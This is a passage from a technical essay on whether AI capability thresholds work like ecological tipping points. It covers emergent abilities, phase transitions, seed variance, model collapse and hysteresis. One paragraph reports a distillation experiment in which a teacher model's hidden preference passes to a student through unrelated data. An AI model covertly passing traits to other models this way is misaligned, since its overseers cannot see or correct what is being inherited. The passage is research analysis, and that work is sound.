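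There is a reasonable case that some AI capability thresholds were chosen with tipping points in mind. Thomä and Caldecott may be right that societies have breaking points, and AI-enabled cyberattacks could push a society towards one. The backlog of unrepaired software flaws described earlier could also have a tipping point. A developer that set its cyber threshold out of fear of these outcomes would have had a tipping point in mind, even if it never mentioned dynamics. The missing estimate would then reflect only how little anyone knows, and the first planetary boundaries were also rough estimates with large gaps in the evidence.

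Anthropic's AI research threshold fits this description best, since the company wants it to detect a real change in dynamics. But the doubling in its definition isn't an estimate of where that change would occur, because the rate of progress could double and then hold steady.

If the opposing argument is right for every capability threshold, the tipping points would lie in software security, the wider society or the research process. Model capability would be only one of the conditions that affect them, as deforestation is for the Amazon. Any slowing down would appear in those systems, as with the backlog of flaws, and not in the models' test scores.

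### What a chosen line can do on its own

A boundary can be useful even if it doesn't mark a tipping point. Kopp and colleagues reject 1.5 °C as a physical threshold but still think that precise targets can be valuable milestones. A target lets people agree in advance when to act and check afterwards whether they did. Capability thresholds work the same way. They have the advantage that a company's own policy specifies which safeguards are due when a model reaches one, whereas no comparable rule applied when carbon dioxide passed 350 ppm.

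A fixed reference point also protects against the shifting baseline that worries Hillebrand. For the planetary boundaries, that point is the Holocene, and for Anthropic's threshold for new weapons, it is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If evaluators instead compared each model with the one before it, every step might look small, and they could approve a series of models that together added a great deal of danger.

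People can also return to the safe side of a boundary. Rockström, Richardson and Steffen say that the world crossed the ozone boundary in the late 1980s and came back after countries phased out the chemicals responsible under the Montreal Protocol. Countries adopted that treaty long before anyone proposed planetary boundaries, so its success isn't evidence that publishing a boundary changes behaviour.

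The freedom to choose a boundary also creates weaknesses. Harm usually grows gradually on both sides of the boundary, while obligations change all at once. A developer may protect a model just below a threshold far less than one just above it, even though the first may be almost as dangerous. Montoya and colleagues describe this moral hazard, which developers can reduce by tightening safeguards in several steps as models improve.

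The other weakness matters more for early warning. Slowing recovery can't show how close a model is to a boundary chosen based only on harm, so the model's developer has to measure the remaining distance directly.

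## Jumps in ability across model scale

A developer who measures the remaining distance to a threshold can plan ahead if ability grows steadily with scale, but may have little time to act if ability jumps. In 2022 researchers, most of them at Google, reported that some abilities do jump, and called this a *phase transition*, a term from physics. Their report is the evidence cited most often by people who think that AI models go through phase transitions. The jumps matter for early-warning theory only if the models before the jump are in a stable state (the first premise) and the jump is the loss of that state (the fourth).

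### The 2022 claim

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They looked mainly at *few-shot prompting*, in which a model sees a few solved problems and then has to solve a new one without further training. They conclude that extrapolating from smaller models cannot predict these abilities.

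The standard example of a jump in ability is arithmetic in OpenAI's GPT-3. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, report its scores on three-digit addition: 1% with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion, and 80% with 175 billion. The last two versions differ almost fourteenfold in training compute, and OpenAI trained no version between them. The data therefore fit either a sudden switch somewhere in that gap or a steady climb across it.

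Arithmetic was one of many such cases. Two of the researchers sorted all 210 tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, and listed 67 as emergent. On dozens of others, including a Python programming challenge, no model at the time did better than chance.

Experts could misread a flat score. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of word meanings, and its developers suggested that its design might be the cause. PaLM, a later Google model with broadly the same design, was trained with about eight times as much compute and did well on the test.

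An ability also doesn't always appear at the same scale. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while two larger models from other families, trained with more compute, did not. Better training data may explain the difference. Scale alone therefore cannot be the control parameter. This doesn't rule out a tipping point, since tipping points can shift when other conditions change, as the Amazon's does with deforestation.

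The jumps also appear when progress is measured by perplexity instead of compute, as OpenAI has proposed for setting limits. Wei and colleagues plotted scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, against both quantities for two families of models, and the curves looked much the same. A limit on perplexity could therefore fall just before a steep rise in some skill.

Wei and colleagues use "phase transition" to mean a dramatic change in behaviour that nobody would have foreseen from smaller systems. This definition concerns what observers can predict, not whether the system is stable. *Emergence* (2025), a survey that ranges from physics to sociology, counts more than 5,500 citations of the 2022 paper and credits it with making the idea of a phase transition in language models "concrete and rigorous". But the 2022 paper's curves only relate scores to scale. They don't show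 a state that a model returns to after a disturbance, so they are not evidence for the first or fourth premise.

### How a smooth gain can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of the jumps come from the researchers' choice of score. One of their examples was the three-digit addition result described earlier, where a score for each digit improved smoothly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the general argument that an all-or-nothing score can jump with scale while the probability the model gives to each correct *token* (a word or part of a word) rises smoothly.

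The ten-step task described earlier gave a steep curve for the same reason, and a longer task gives a steeper one. With 50 independent steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the task 0.5% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes 60% of the time. The table shows a series of models, each making half as many errors per step as the one before.

| Errors per step | Steps right | Whole task right |
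|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 90% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 95% | 8% |
| 2.5% | 97.5% | 28% |
| 1.25% | 98.75% | 53% |
| 0.625% | 99.4% | 73% |

On a 200-question test, the first model would probably get no questions right and the second about one, so both would seem to lack the ability entirely. Three models later, the score would be above 50%. Yet nothing unusual happens between any two rows, and the last column shows only a steep response.

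Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and thought it incomplete. Some jumps occurred on multiple-choice tests, where a model gives one answer and has no chain of steps to get wrong. Others remained when the researchers gave partial credit.

They also measured the *loss* on six emergent tasks, which is higher when a model gives less probability to the correct answer. The loss improved even among models too small to beat chance, so those models were getting better even though their scores were not. On the three tasks where models wrote out their answers, the loss began to improve faster at about the scale where the score rose sharply. On the three multiple-choice tasks, larger models at first gave less extreme probabilities to both right and wrong answers. The two sets of probabilities began to separate only at a certain scale, and accuracy then rose.

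These measurements are some evidence against a fold. If a model's state had jumped from one value to another, a continuous measure of the same ability should have jumped at the same scale, but the loss started to improve much earlier. The evidence is not conclusive, because something did change faster at the later bend in the loss.

A smooth loss on text in general would be much weaker evidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep-learning theory, describes a model in which networks learn many separate skills, each one suddenly and the most common first. The overall loss is the combined frequency of the skills not yet learned. With thousands of skills, it falls in steps too small to see. Individual abilities could therefore jump while overall text prediction improved smoothly.

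### Hundreds of models at each size

Most of this debate relied on one trained model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small models at each size with different seeds. They started from the cases that Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation doesn't cover, since about 8% of the BIG-Bench tasks with the sharpest jumps still jumped abruptly when scored with other metrics.

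The researchers tested the models on counting and addition, using longer sequences than the models had seen in training. The counting models trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and had to count through 60. The addition models trained on lengths of up to 35 and had to handle length 40. The researchers varied network width and depth separately, and used 250 seeds at each size for counting and 200 for addition.

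At many sizes, the models' scores fell into two clusters, one high and one low. Increasing the size mostly changed how many runs ended up in each cluster. The share of runs that scored above 20% grew gradually, and so did the average score of those runs, except for a jump between two and three layers. The most common score, however, jumped from low to high at a particular size.

The researchers also drew the usual kind of curve by following a single seed across model sizes. On the counting task, one seed gave a sharp jump and another gave an almost straight line, although the data and training settings were the same. Even with a fixed seed, the curve doesn't track one system across sizes, because a small network's random initial weights have no meaningful relation to a larger network's.

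An invented example shows how this produces jumps. Suppose that failing runs score 5%, successful runs score 90%, and the chance of success is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five increasing sizes. The average score then rises by 17 points at every step, from 13.5% to 81.5%. But a researcher who trained one model at each size would have a 57% chance of seeing a single jump from failure to success, which could come at any of the four steps. Most of the remaining curves would go up and down. The spread across seeds, which might itself serve as a warning, would be largest at the middle size.

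On the counting task, average accuracy fell and then recovered as the networks got wider. The dip came from a temporary fall in the chance that a run succeeded, while accuracy among successful runs improved throughout. If a dangerous ability behaved like this, a developer who trained one larger model and saw it fail might wrongly conclude that the ability was further off than before.

Zhao and colleagues checked whether all-or-nothing scoring had created the clusters. They took the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer and averaged it over the test. This measure is continuous, so it has no cutoff that could split the models into two groups, but the clusters remained. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, counts such two-cluster results among the discontinuities that continuous scores don't remove.

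### Larger models and a grammar test

Training hundreds of large models is too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues used a cheaper method for the next experiment. They took two Qwen2.5 language models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and reset each model's last attention layer and output layer to random numbers. They then trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. The main text reports 80 random resets for each mixture, although an appendix gives 20 for the larger model's mixtures.

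When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most versions of the smaller model scored close to zero because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format. When the share was 10%, the versions split into two clusters, one near zero and one at or above 25%, the score expected from random guessing among four options. When it was above 20%, every version scored around 25% or higher. The larger model needed less of this data, and all of its versions scored around 25% or higher when the share was 10%.

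The loss also fell into clusters, and a statistical test on the smaller model at 10% showed that a single-peaked distribution was very unlikely to have produced them. In some settings, clusters appeared in the loss but not in the accuracy score. The loss on the training data as a whole formed one smooth peak, so the split was specific to the particular skill.

This is the closest the study comes to real language models, but the ability involved is modest. Success mostly meant relearning how to answer in the required format, with some recovery of knowledge. The versions also shared almost all of their starting parameters, so they were much more alike than separately trained models would be.

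The grammar test makes it easier to see what the clusters are. Models had to turn statements into questions by moving a verb to the front, and every example of this in the training data fitted either of two rules. The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb, so "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" becomes "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" The other rule moves the first auxiliary verb, which gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

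With 80 seeds for each design, three-layer models mostly scored around 70% on sentences where the rules give different answers, so they followed neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, while some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule and applied it every time.

### Clusters and stable states

Two clusters at one scale are the closest match in this evidence to the alternative states of a lake. Copies of a model with the same data and design reach different outcomes when they start from different random numbers, as the yeast populations did when they started at different densities. The grammar models fit the comparison best, since each rule is a complete solution that a network can use consistently.

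The first premise, however, also requires a model to return to its cluster after a disturbance. Dai and colleagues gave the yeast a dose of salt and watched whether it recovered. Nobody in this study took a model that had learned the wrong rule, slightly changed its parameters, trained it further and watched whether it returned to its cluster. The study therefore could not measure a recovery rate or whether that rate fell.

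Even if such an experiment succeeded, it would show a stable state only within the training of one model. That isn't enough for a series of models, because when a lake turns murky, the same lake leaves one state for the other. In this study, each model size was a new draw, and no model moved from the failing cluster to the successful one as scale increased. This is like taking one ball from each of a row of urns in which the proportion of red balls gradually increases. A change from blue to red between neighbouring urns doesn't mean that blue balls had become unstable.

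The fourth premise also requires a state to vanish at the threshold. The study contains two events that could pass for this.

On the addition task, no model succeeded with fewer than three layers or a width of less than two attention heads, the units that relate tokens to each other. A cluster of successful models appeared suddenly at that minimum size. On the counting task, one-layer models were almost perfect on familiar lengths but never succeeded on longer ones, however wide they were. Zhao and colleagues interpret the minimum size as the capacity a network needs to learn the skill at all. That minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

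This may resemble a fold in reverse, with a new state appearing instead of an old one vanishing. The two-state equation from earlier, dx/dt = −x³ + x + φ, shows why such a fold would give no warning. As φ rises, the right-hand state appears at φ ≈ −0.385, while the left-hand state survives until φ ≈ 0.385. When the new state appears, a system in the old one recovers at a rate of 3, faster than at any later point as φ rises toward the old state's own fold.

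The second event is that the failing cluster disappeared from the largest counting models. Failure could have become impossible, as at a fold, or only rare. With 250 runs and no failures, the true failure rate could still be around 1%. The failing cluster's share also shrank gradually as models grew, which fits a rising chance of success better than the sudden loss of a state.

The results therefore give some indirect support to the first premise, because training can have more than one settled outcome, but very little to the fourth. They also come from counting, addition, grammar and a test format, which are much simpler than the multi-step tasks in developers' thresholds for weapons or cyberattacks. Nobody has shown that dangerous abilities split into clusters in the same way.

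### What physicists mean by a phase transition

Krakauer and colleagues object to how AI researchers use the word "emergence". In complex systems research, their field, a property is emergent if a system's parts organise themselves so that a simpler description can predict the system's behaviour. Fluid dynamics, for example, predicts how water flows without tracking each molecule. Emergence can be gradual, and abrupt changes can have other causes. They give the example of a computer program whose performance jumps because the programmer has added the last part it needs to work.

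They also list differences between the jumps in AI scores and physical phase transitions. It is unclear whether abilities have distinct phases, and an ability that seems to jump may improve smoothly when scored another way. In physics, the control parameter is usually a single quantity such as temperature, whereas "scale" covers an enormous amount of text and billions of interacting parameters. Test scores alone cannot show that a network has reorganised internally, so researchers would have to look inside it.

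The difference about internal reorganisation matters most for the first premise. If a language model has a stable state, its test score probably reflects that state only roughly, so a jump in the score could come from the test rather than from a change in the state.

A further difficulty is that a physical phase transition is perfectly sharp only in a system of infinite size. Suppose that the N parts of a system must all adopt one of two arrangements together, and that conditions favour the second arrangement by an amount s per part. The chance of finding the system in the second arrangement is then

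1/(1 + e^(−Ns))

This curve is smooth for any finite N and becomes a true step only when N is infinite. With 10 parts, s has to increase by about 0.44 to take the chance from 10% to 90%. With 1,000 parts, an increase of 0.0044 is enough. A glass of water contains nearly 10²⁵ molecules, so the range of s is far too narrow to measure and the change looks instantaneous.

A real model is finite, so even a phase transition would appear in it as a steep but smooth curve. Zhao's monograph includes this in its definition of a candidate for emergence, where the curve for every finite model is smooth and only the limit of those curves changes sharply. The smoothness or steepness of a curve is therefore not enough to tell whether there is a phase transition.

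Physicists deal with this using *finite-size scaling*, which means measuring the whole curve at several sizes and checking whether it steepens as theory predicts. In the example, the curves for 10 and 1,000 parts differ greatly when plotted against s but coincide when plotted against N times s. There is no reason to expect a steep response that isn't a phase transition to pass this test.

The usual plots of AI ability have model size on the horizontal axis and give only one point per size, so they can't be used for this test, which needs a whole curve for each size as some other quantity varies. *Latent Object Permanence* (2026) gives the scaling formula for language models, with size and the control parameter as separate quantities, but only as a hypothesis. Its models come from five families and range from 1.5 to about 30 billion parameters, so differences in data and design would be mixed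 up with the effect of size.

The Qwen experiment comes closer to the right design because it varied the share of MMLU questions for two sizes of the same model. As that share rose from 5% to above 20%, the smaller model went from almost always failing to use the required format to always using it. The larger model made the same change at lower shares. By testing several more sizes, researchers could check whether the change becomes sharper as models grow or only happens at lower shares.

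A positive result would support the idea of two states but would not establish the fourth premise. The phase transition could be a switch to the better state, like freezing, which can happen with little slowing down beforehand.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) compares its result to this kind of transition. Hong and Hong trained a model with 3.6 million parameters on Shakespeare's text, one character at a time, with five seeds. Between about the 230th and 250th rounds of training, several measures of the model's writing changed together. The average length of its correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the variety of misspelled words peaked and then collapsed. The loss did not change abruptly. Hong and Hong interpret the brief deterioration as a sign that the model was crossing a barrier between two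 states.

The result concerns a change during training at a single model size, so it is not evidence of a transition across scale. Hong and Hong leave finite-size scaling and tests for hysteresis and critical slowing down to future work. They suggest that their statistics might one day warn of jumps in the abilities of larger models. Their main statistic is the variance of the number of correct words in each stretch of 21 words, divided by the mean. It measures how evenly a model's correct words are spread through its text, not how quickly the model recovers from a disturbance.

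## Stable states and restoring forces across separately trained models

To measure how long a system takes to recover, a researcher has to disturb it and then measure the same system again later. This is difficult with a series of AI models because a developer usually replaces a model instead of waiting for it to recover.

### A weak generation

Suppose a developer's first four models solve 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of a set of hacking problems. On that trend, the fifth would solve 60%, but a fault in its training data leaves it at 45%. The developer finds the fault and trains a sixth model from new random parameters, with clean data and more compute. It solves 70%, which is on the original trend.

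The sixth model scored 70% because of its own compute, data and methods, and it would have scored about the same if the fifth model had been excellent. The scores look like a recovery on a graph, but no restoring force produced them. A storm's effect on a lake lingers after the storm, whereas whatever lowered the fifth model's score did not affect the sixth.

In a series of separately trained models, each score is the result expected from the training recipe plus random variation from that run. If this variation is independent between runs, deviations from the trend have zero autocorrelation, no matter how close the models are to a dangerous ability. One model's deviation doesn't carry over to the next, so there is no recovery that could slow down as a threshold approaches.

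The same reasoning applies to an unusually good model. If the fifth model had beaten the trend because of a new training method, the developer would have kept the method, and the sixth would probably have been better still. With a restoring force, the series would have fallen back toward the trend.

The best candidate for a restoring force is the developer, which tests each model and works to correct any shortfall, much as a controller keeps an aircraft steady in the study by van Beers and colleagues. But developers correct only shortfalls, and their target keeps rising. To satisfy the fourth premise, this correction would also have to weaken as a model approached the threshold for a dangerous ability, and fail at the threshold. It is hard to see why engineers would get worse at repairing faulty data as a model neared a cyberattack threshold.

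### Plateaus and trends

A flat series of scores is not evidence of a stable state either. Suppose four successive models solve 61%, 62%, 61% and 62% of the problems. The developer may have used nearly the same recipe each time, or the remaining problems may contain errors that make them unsolvable. A restoring force might also be holding the score at that level, but the scores alone aren't enough to establish that.

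A rising trend doesn't rule out a stable state, because the stable state itself can move, as it does in the fold equation.

A developer could settle the matter by training the sixth model twice with the same recipe, once after the weak fifth model and once after a normal one, and continuing both lines in the same way through the seventh and eighth models. If the two lines differ no more than runs with different seeds would, the weak model had no detectable effect on its successors. If the gap between them shrinks with each model, there is a restoring force. If the gap persists in full, the series has memory but no restoring force.

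A series can therefore show a measurable recovery only if each generation influences the next and something gradually removes that influence.

### What passes from one model to the next

Models do influence their successors, partly through *synthetic data*, meaning text or images that a model has generated. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of Orca, a language model whose developers fine-tuned it on answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4. Another example is Phi-3, a small model that relies heavily on data from larger ones. Machine-written text also enters training sets by accident, because developers collect much of their data from the web.

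In *distillation*, a developer trains a student model to imitate a teacher model. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave a teacher a preference for owls, had it generate data unrelated to owls, and trained a student on the data. The student came to prefer owls too, but not when the teacher and student came from different base models. A new generation with its own random starting parameters would therefore probably not inherit such a hidden trait. Xie and Hu leave open whether the trait would survive several rounds of distillation. Testing this would measure how quickly the trait fades.

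Successive models are most strongly linked when they reuse the same base model. If a developer continues to train an existing model and sells the result under a new name, the parameters carry over. Such a series is closer to one long training run than to a set of separately trained models.

AI-written code links successive models more loosely. A good coding model may help engineers build its successor sooner, but this affects the pace of progress and doesn't set a capability level that the successor would return to after a disturbance.

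Inheritance alone makes a deviation persist from one model generation to the next. The deviation shrinks only through what is new in the next generation, such as fresh human data or a different design. Distillation can even pull a student away from its predecessor's level, since the student moves towards its teacher.

### Training on model-made data

Researchers have studied what happens when each model trains wholly or partly on the output of the previous one. This form of inheritance is simple enough to write as a *map*, a rule that turns each generation into the next. A *fixed point* is a model that the map reproduces unchanged. It is a stable state if nearby models move closer to it with each generation.

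*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) examines the extreme case, in which each generation learns only from the last one's output. Suppose that a model perfectly copies the frequencies in its data, that one outcome has a frequency of 1 in 1,000, and that each dataset contains 1,000 examples. The next dataset has a 37% chance of omitting that outcome. If it does, the model trained on it gives the outcome a probability of zero, and the outcome never comes back. Given enough generations, every outcome but one disappears. Shumailov and colleagues call this kind of degeneration *model collapse*.

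In this extreme case, the original mixture of outcomes isn't a stable state. An outcome's expected share in the next generation equals its share in this one, so nothing corrects a chance rise or fall. The shares follow a random walk that stops only when one outcome remains.

Shumailov and colleagues also ran the loop on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. After training on real text, it had a perplexity of 34 on the test text. Later generations, trained on their predecessors' output, had perplexities 20 to 28 points higher, which is worse. When each generation also saw a random 10% of the original text, the increase was minor.

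Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, worked out when such a mixture is stable. In their map, each generation trains on all the real data plus λ model-made examples for every real one. The fixed point is the model that best fits an unlimited supply of real data. Retraining from that point produces the same model, because no other model fits the real data better and a model always fits its own output best.

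If a model drifts away from the fixed point, its output draws the next model towards the place it drifted to, and the real data draw it back. The real data therefore supply the restoring force. The theorem of Bertrand and colleagues guarantees that the fixed point is stable if

λ(1 + Lε/α) < 1/2

Here ε is the distance between the best model's output and the real data, α measures how sharply the fit worsens as the parameters move away from their best values, and L measures how much that sharpness depends on the data. The condition holds if the best model is good enough and the model-made share is small enough. If k is the left-hand side and the first model starts close enough, each generation cuts the remaining distance to at most k/(1 − k) of what it was. At k = 0.25, each generation leaves at most a third of the distance.

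In experiments with image generators, one type stayed stable on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, even when trained on equal numbers of real and model-made images. On a set of 70,000 faces, it stayed stable only when λ was below 0.5. Every generator trained only on its own output got steadily worse. Each generation continued from its predecessor's parameters, so the results describe one repeatedly retrained model more than a series of new ones.

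### How fast a deviation fades

The simplest version has a single parameter, the average of the data. Suppose the real average is 10 and the current model's estimate is 12 by chance. If each new training set is half real data and half data made by the latest model, the next set averages 11, so the next model's estimate is 11, and the following two are 10.5 and 10.25. If 95% of each set is model-made, the next three estimates are about 11.90, 11.81 and 11.71.

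If d is the distance from the fixed point, then

d(next) = a × d(now)

In this example, a is the model-made share of the data. Wei, Zhang and Zhang's more general formula gives the same factor for a one-parameter model that fits the real data perfectly. The recovery rate per generation is −ln(a), which falls to zero as a rises to 1. If each generation adds fresh random error of strength σ, autocorrelation and variance depend on a as they depended on the loop gain g earlier.

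| Factor a | Left after 3 generations | Left after 10 generations | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | σ² |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.1% | 1.3σ² |
| 0.8 | 51% | 11% | 2.8σ² |
| 0.95 | 86% | 60% | 10.3σ² |

The top row is the developer whose sixth model used nothing from its fifth. The other rows behave like a lake, with a stable state, a control parameter (the model-made share), and noise that disturbs the series. If the share increased slowly over many generations, variance and autocorrelation would rise long before a reached 1. At a = 1, this linear system becomes a random walk rather than jumping to another state.

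The example is stable for any share of model-made data below 100%, whereas the theorem guarantees stability only up to a third. The theorem's condition is sufficient, and Bertrand and colleagues say it is an open question whether anything like it is necessary.

This is the clearest case of a stable state across generations, but it does not satisfy the fourth premise. A series that leaves this state loses variety and accuracy, whereas one that crosses a capability threshold gains an ability. If a developer adds compute and human-written data, the stable state moves to a better model, and the model-generated share of the training data may fall. The series could then cross a weapons threshold while becoming more stable.

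### When old data stay in the pile

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers rarely discard old data. Meta trained its Llama models on 1.4 trillion tokens in the first generation, 2 trillion in the second and 15 trillion in the third, and these datasets presumably accumulated both human and machine text.

To test this, they trained series of small language models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on simple children's stories. Each generation was a separate model trained from new random parameters. The loss on real test stories rose from one generation to the next when each model's stories replaced the previous dataset, but stayed level or fell when the stories were added to it. The larger dataset doesn't fully explain this difference, because models trained on equally large datasets of only model-written stories still got worse,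 though more slowly.

They explain the difference with linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If new data replace the old, the expected error after n generations is n times the first model's error. If data accumulate, the multiplier is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations, the multipliers are 10 and 1.55.

An error that stays bounded is not the same as one that shrinks. If e₁, e₂ and e₃ are the random errors that enter at each generation, the third model's total error is

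e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3

The first model's error carries over undiminished to every later model. The previous model is already the best fit to everything in the pile, including the real data, so fitting the next model to the pile gives nearly the same result. The newest batch shifts the fit only slightly because it is a small part of the total. In the notation above, a equals 1 and the noise gets weaker each time.

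Early-warning statistics would give a false alarm here, because the error has an upper limit and the series has no threshold to cross. Across many copies of this series, the variance of the error rises by 46% between the first and fifth generations. The correlation between one model's error and the next model's rises from 0.89 for the first pair of models to 0.99 for the fifth and sixth. Both increases resemble those expected when a system is approaching a tipping point.

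Accumulation doesn't make model-made data harmless. In the image experiments of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, the error still rose slowly and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that the final model of an accumulating series is worse than one trained purely on real data. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a theoretical result that even 0.1% synthetic data can stop models from improving as their datasets grow. These findings are about quality, and a series could still settle at a stable level that is worse than necessary. It is also unclear how far they apply to the largest models. According to *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), researchers are still studying the conditions under which the theoretical risks appear at large scale.

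Developers also train on one another's models, so a single company's series may not be the whole system. Wei, Zhang and Zhang replace the factor a with a table of factors, one for each pair of models. Each factor bounds how strongly a deviation in one model affects the next version of the other. The network is stable if the table's *spectral radius*, its long-run growth factor, is below 1. Suppose two models train on real data and on each other's output, with factors of 1.5 and 0.5. A deviation that passes through both models shrinks to at most 75% of its size, so the pair is stable even though one of them can amplify errors. The analysis assumes that a fixed point exists, and its experiments cover only artificial data and CIFAR-10.

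Some researchers have looked for warning signs in these loops. Xie and Hu list signals to monitor, such as a falling number of distinct phrases and early losses on rare topics. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) reports that *predictive entropy*, a measure of how widely a model spreads its predictions, shrinks well before standard test results show any damage. Such signals could be useful, but they reflect early damage rather than slower recovery from disturbances. *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (2026) does start from research on critical slowing down, but its main data come from financial markets and a recommender system, and it uses repeated model training only as a secondary check.

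### Many seeds instead of many generations

The AI equivalent of the replicate yeast populations would be many models trained at each of several scales, with the same recipe but different random seeds. Researchers could then check whether the scores at each scale become more spread out closer to the point where an ability appears.

The variance formula σ²/(2λ) applies to copies that noise keeps disturbing and a restoring force keeps pulling back. The yeast met this condition because each population had settled and was still fluctuating from day to day. A model starts from a random state, trains and then stops. The spread across seeds would reveal a loss of stability only if training pulled different starts towards the same outcome and this pull weakened as scale increased.

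The disturbance from changing the seed would also have to be equally strong at every scale. This is because independent runs have no order in time, so they have no autocorrelation that could distinguish stronger noise from weaker stability.

Estimating variance also takes many runs. If scores follow a bell curve, an estimate of their variance from n runs has a standard error of about √(2/(n − 1)) times the true value. The standard error is 71% of the true value for 5 runs, 20% for 50 and 10% for 200. Researchers can afford 200 runs of a tiny model but not of a frontier model.

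The spread can also grow for a reason unrelated to stability, when runs split into failing and successful clusters as they did for Zhao and colleagues. If the clusters are a distance D apart and a share p of runs succeeds, the variance between them is p(1 − p)D². As p rises from 5% to 50%, this variance increases more than fivefold, about as much as in the fold example. The failing runs may be no less stable than before, because the increase requires only a higher chance of success.

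A fair test would therefore measure the spread inside the failing cluster. If failure were a stable state that was weakening, the cluster should widen before runs began to leave it. If the cluster stayed narrow while the share of successes grew, seeds would not be a valid substitute for a time series for that ability.

The addition experiment offers some evidence against the idea, because the successful cluster appeared suddenly instead of splitting off gradually from the failing one. But it covered only one arithmetic task, and model sizes changed by whole layers or attention heads, so it couldn't have detected a gradual loosening between neighbouring sizes.

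### Tests for a candidate state variable

Looking for a slower recovery requires a quantity that could plausibly have a stable state. Li and Lu propose tests for identifying such a quantity in *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* (preprint, November 2026). They are looking for an *order parameter*, which in physics is a quantity that distinguishes one phase from another, such as a magnet's magnetisation.

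In their theory, an AI system's capability S feeds back on itself and settles where S = F(S), where F(S) is the capability that a level S can sustain. The slope of F at zero, which they call Γ, plays the same role as a. If Γ is below 1, a small capability dies away and zero is the stable state. If Γ is above 1, it grows until it settles at a positive level. To count as an order parameter, a measured quantity has to pass four tests:

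- In the ordered phase, its value does not drift as the system gets larger.
- It obeys an equation like S = F(S), with coefficients that don't depend on the system's size.
- It follows the power laws expected near a critical point.
- The fitted curve has the right shape at the extremes, and never predicts a share above 100%, for example.

Li and Lu first ran their scaling analysis on the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet with a known solution. They estimated a critical temperature of 2.256, close to the exact value of 2.269. One of their two estimated exponents was also close, at 1.037 instead of 1. The other was 0.094 instead of 0.125, an error they attribute to the limited size of the simulated magnet.

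Two simulated feedback systems then passed all four tests. One is a network whose units respond to one another's output, and the other is a group of units that each switch on with a probability that depends on how many are already on. Li and Lu gave the resting network a small pulse and estimated its feedback strength from the response, with an error of less than 0.0001. At the critical strength, activity faded as a power of time instead of exponentially, which is critical slowing down. The measured exponent was −0.4985, compared with a theoretical −0.5.

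Nine other candidates, including measures of capability and of the patterns inside neural networks, failed. Eight failed outright, for instance because they drifted with size. The ninth looked promising until Li and Lu found that smooth artificial data with no critical point did about as well.

Capability measures drift with size, which is expected because developers build larger models to raise them. The drift still fits poorly with early-warning theory, which treats capability as the quantity that undergoes the bifurcation. Li and Lu conclude that the order parameter must be a collective property of a system with real feedback, such as one that learns from its own output, rather than a measure of what the system can do. This supports the view that a capability threshold is a level of task success with no underlying stable state, but nine candidates are too few to settle the question.

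The preprint has other weaknesses. Li and Lu chose the equations of the two systems that passed, so those passes show that the tests can recognise feedback in a system built to have it. Their own rule for the drift test requires at least four sizes, but they report only three for the network. They also rewrote that test after noticing that it would reject any quantity with ordinary size effects, although the candidate that prompted the change still failed the revised version. Li and Lu acknowledge that they have not verified any of their claims on a real system.

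The pulse test could be adapted to a series of language models. A researcher could plant a fault in one generation's training data, train its successors with and without the fault, and measure how much of the difference remained after one, two and three generations. Using small models like those of Gerstgrasser and colleagues would limit the cost, and repeating the experiment with larger models would show whether the fault fades more slowly as scale increases.

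## Hysteresis and irreversibility

Researchers can look for a fold without a long series of measurements by testing for hysteresis. They slowly raise the control parameter until the state changes, slowly lower it again, and check whether the change reverses at the same point.

In the two-state equation from earlier, the system jumps to the right-hand state when φ rises to about 0.385 and jumps back only when φ falls to about −0.385. At φ = 0, it is therefore in the left-hand state as φ rises and in the right-hand state as φ falls. A response that is merely steep has the same value at a given φ in both directions.

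Human skill might show hysteresis too. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) models people whose use of AI rises, stays high and then returns to zero. In the model, their skill never recovers without a further push, such as investment in training. Park and colleagues predict a similar asymmetry.

### Training with less compute

Suppose a developer trains one model with 10²⁴ operations and another with 10²⁵, and only the larger one can write working attack code. The developer then trains a third model with 10²⁴ operations, using the same methods and data as the first but new random initial parameters. This run uses nothing from the larger model and differs from the first only in its seed, so the third model should also be unable to write working attack code.

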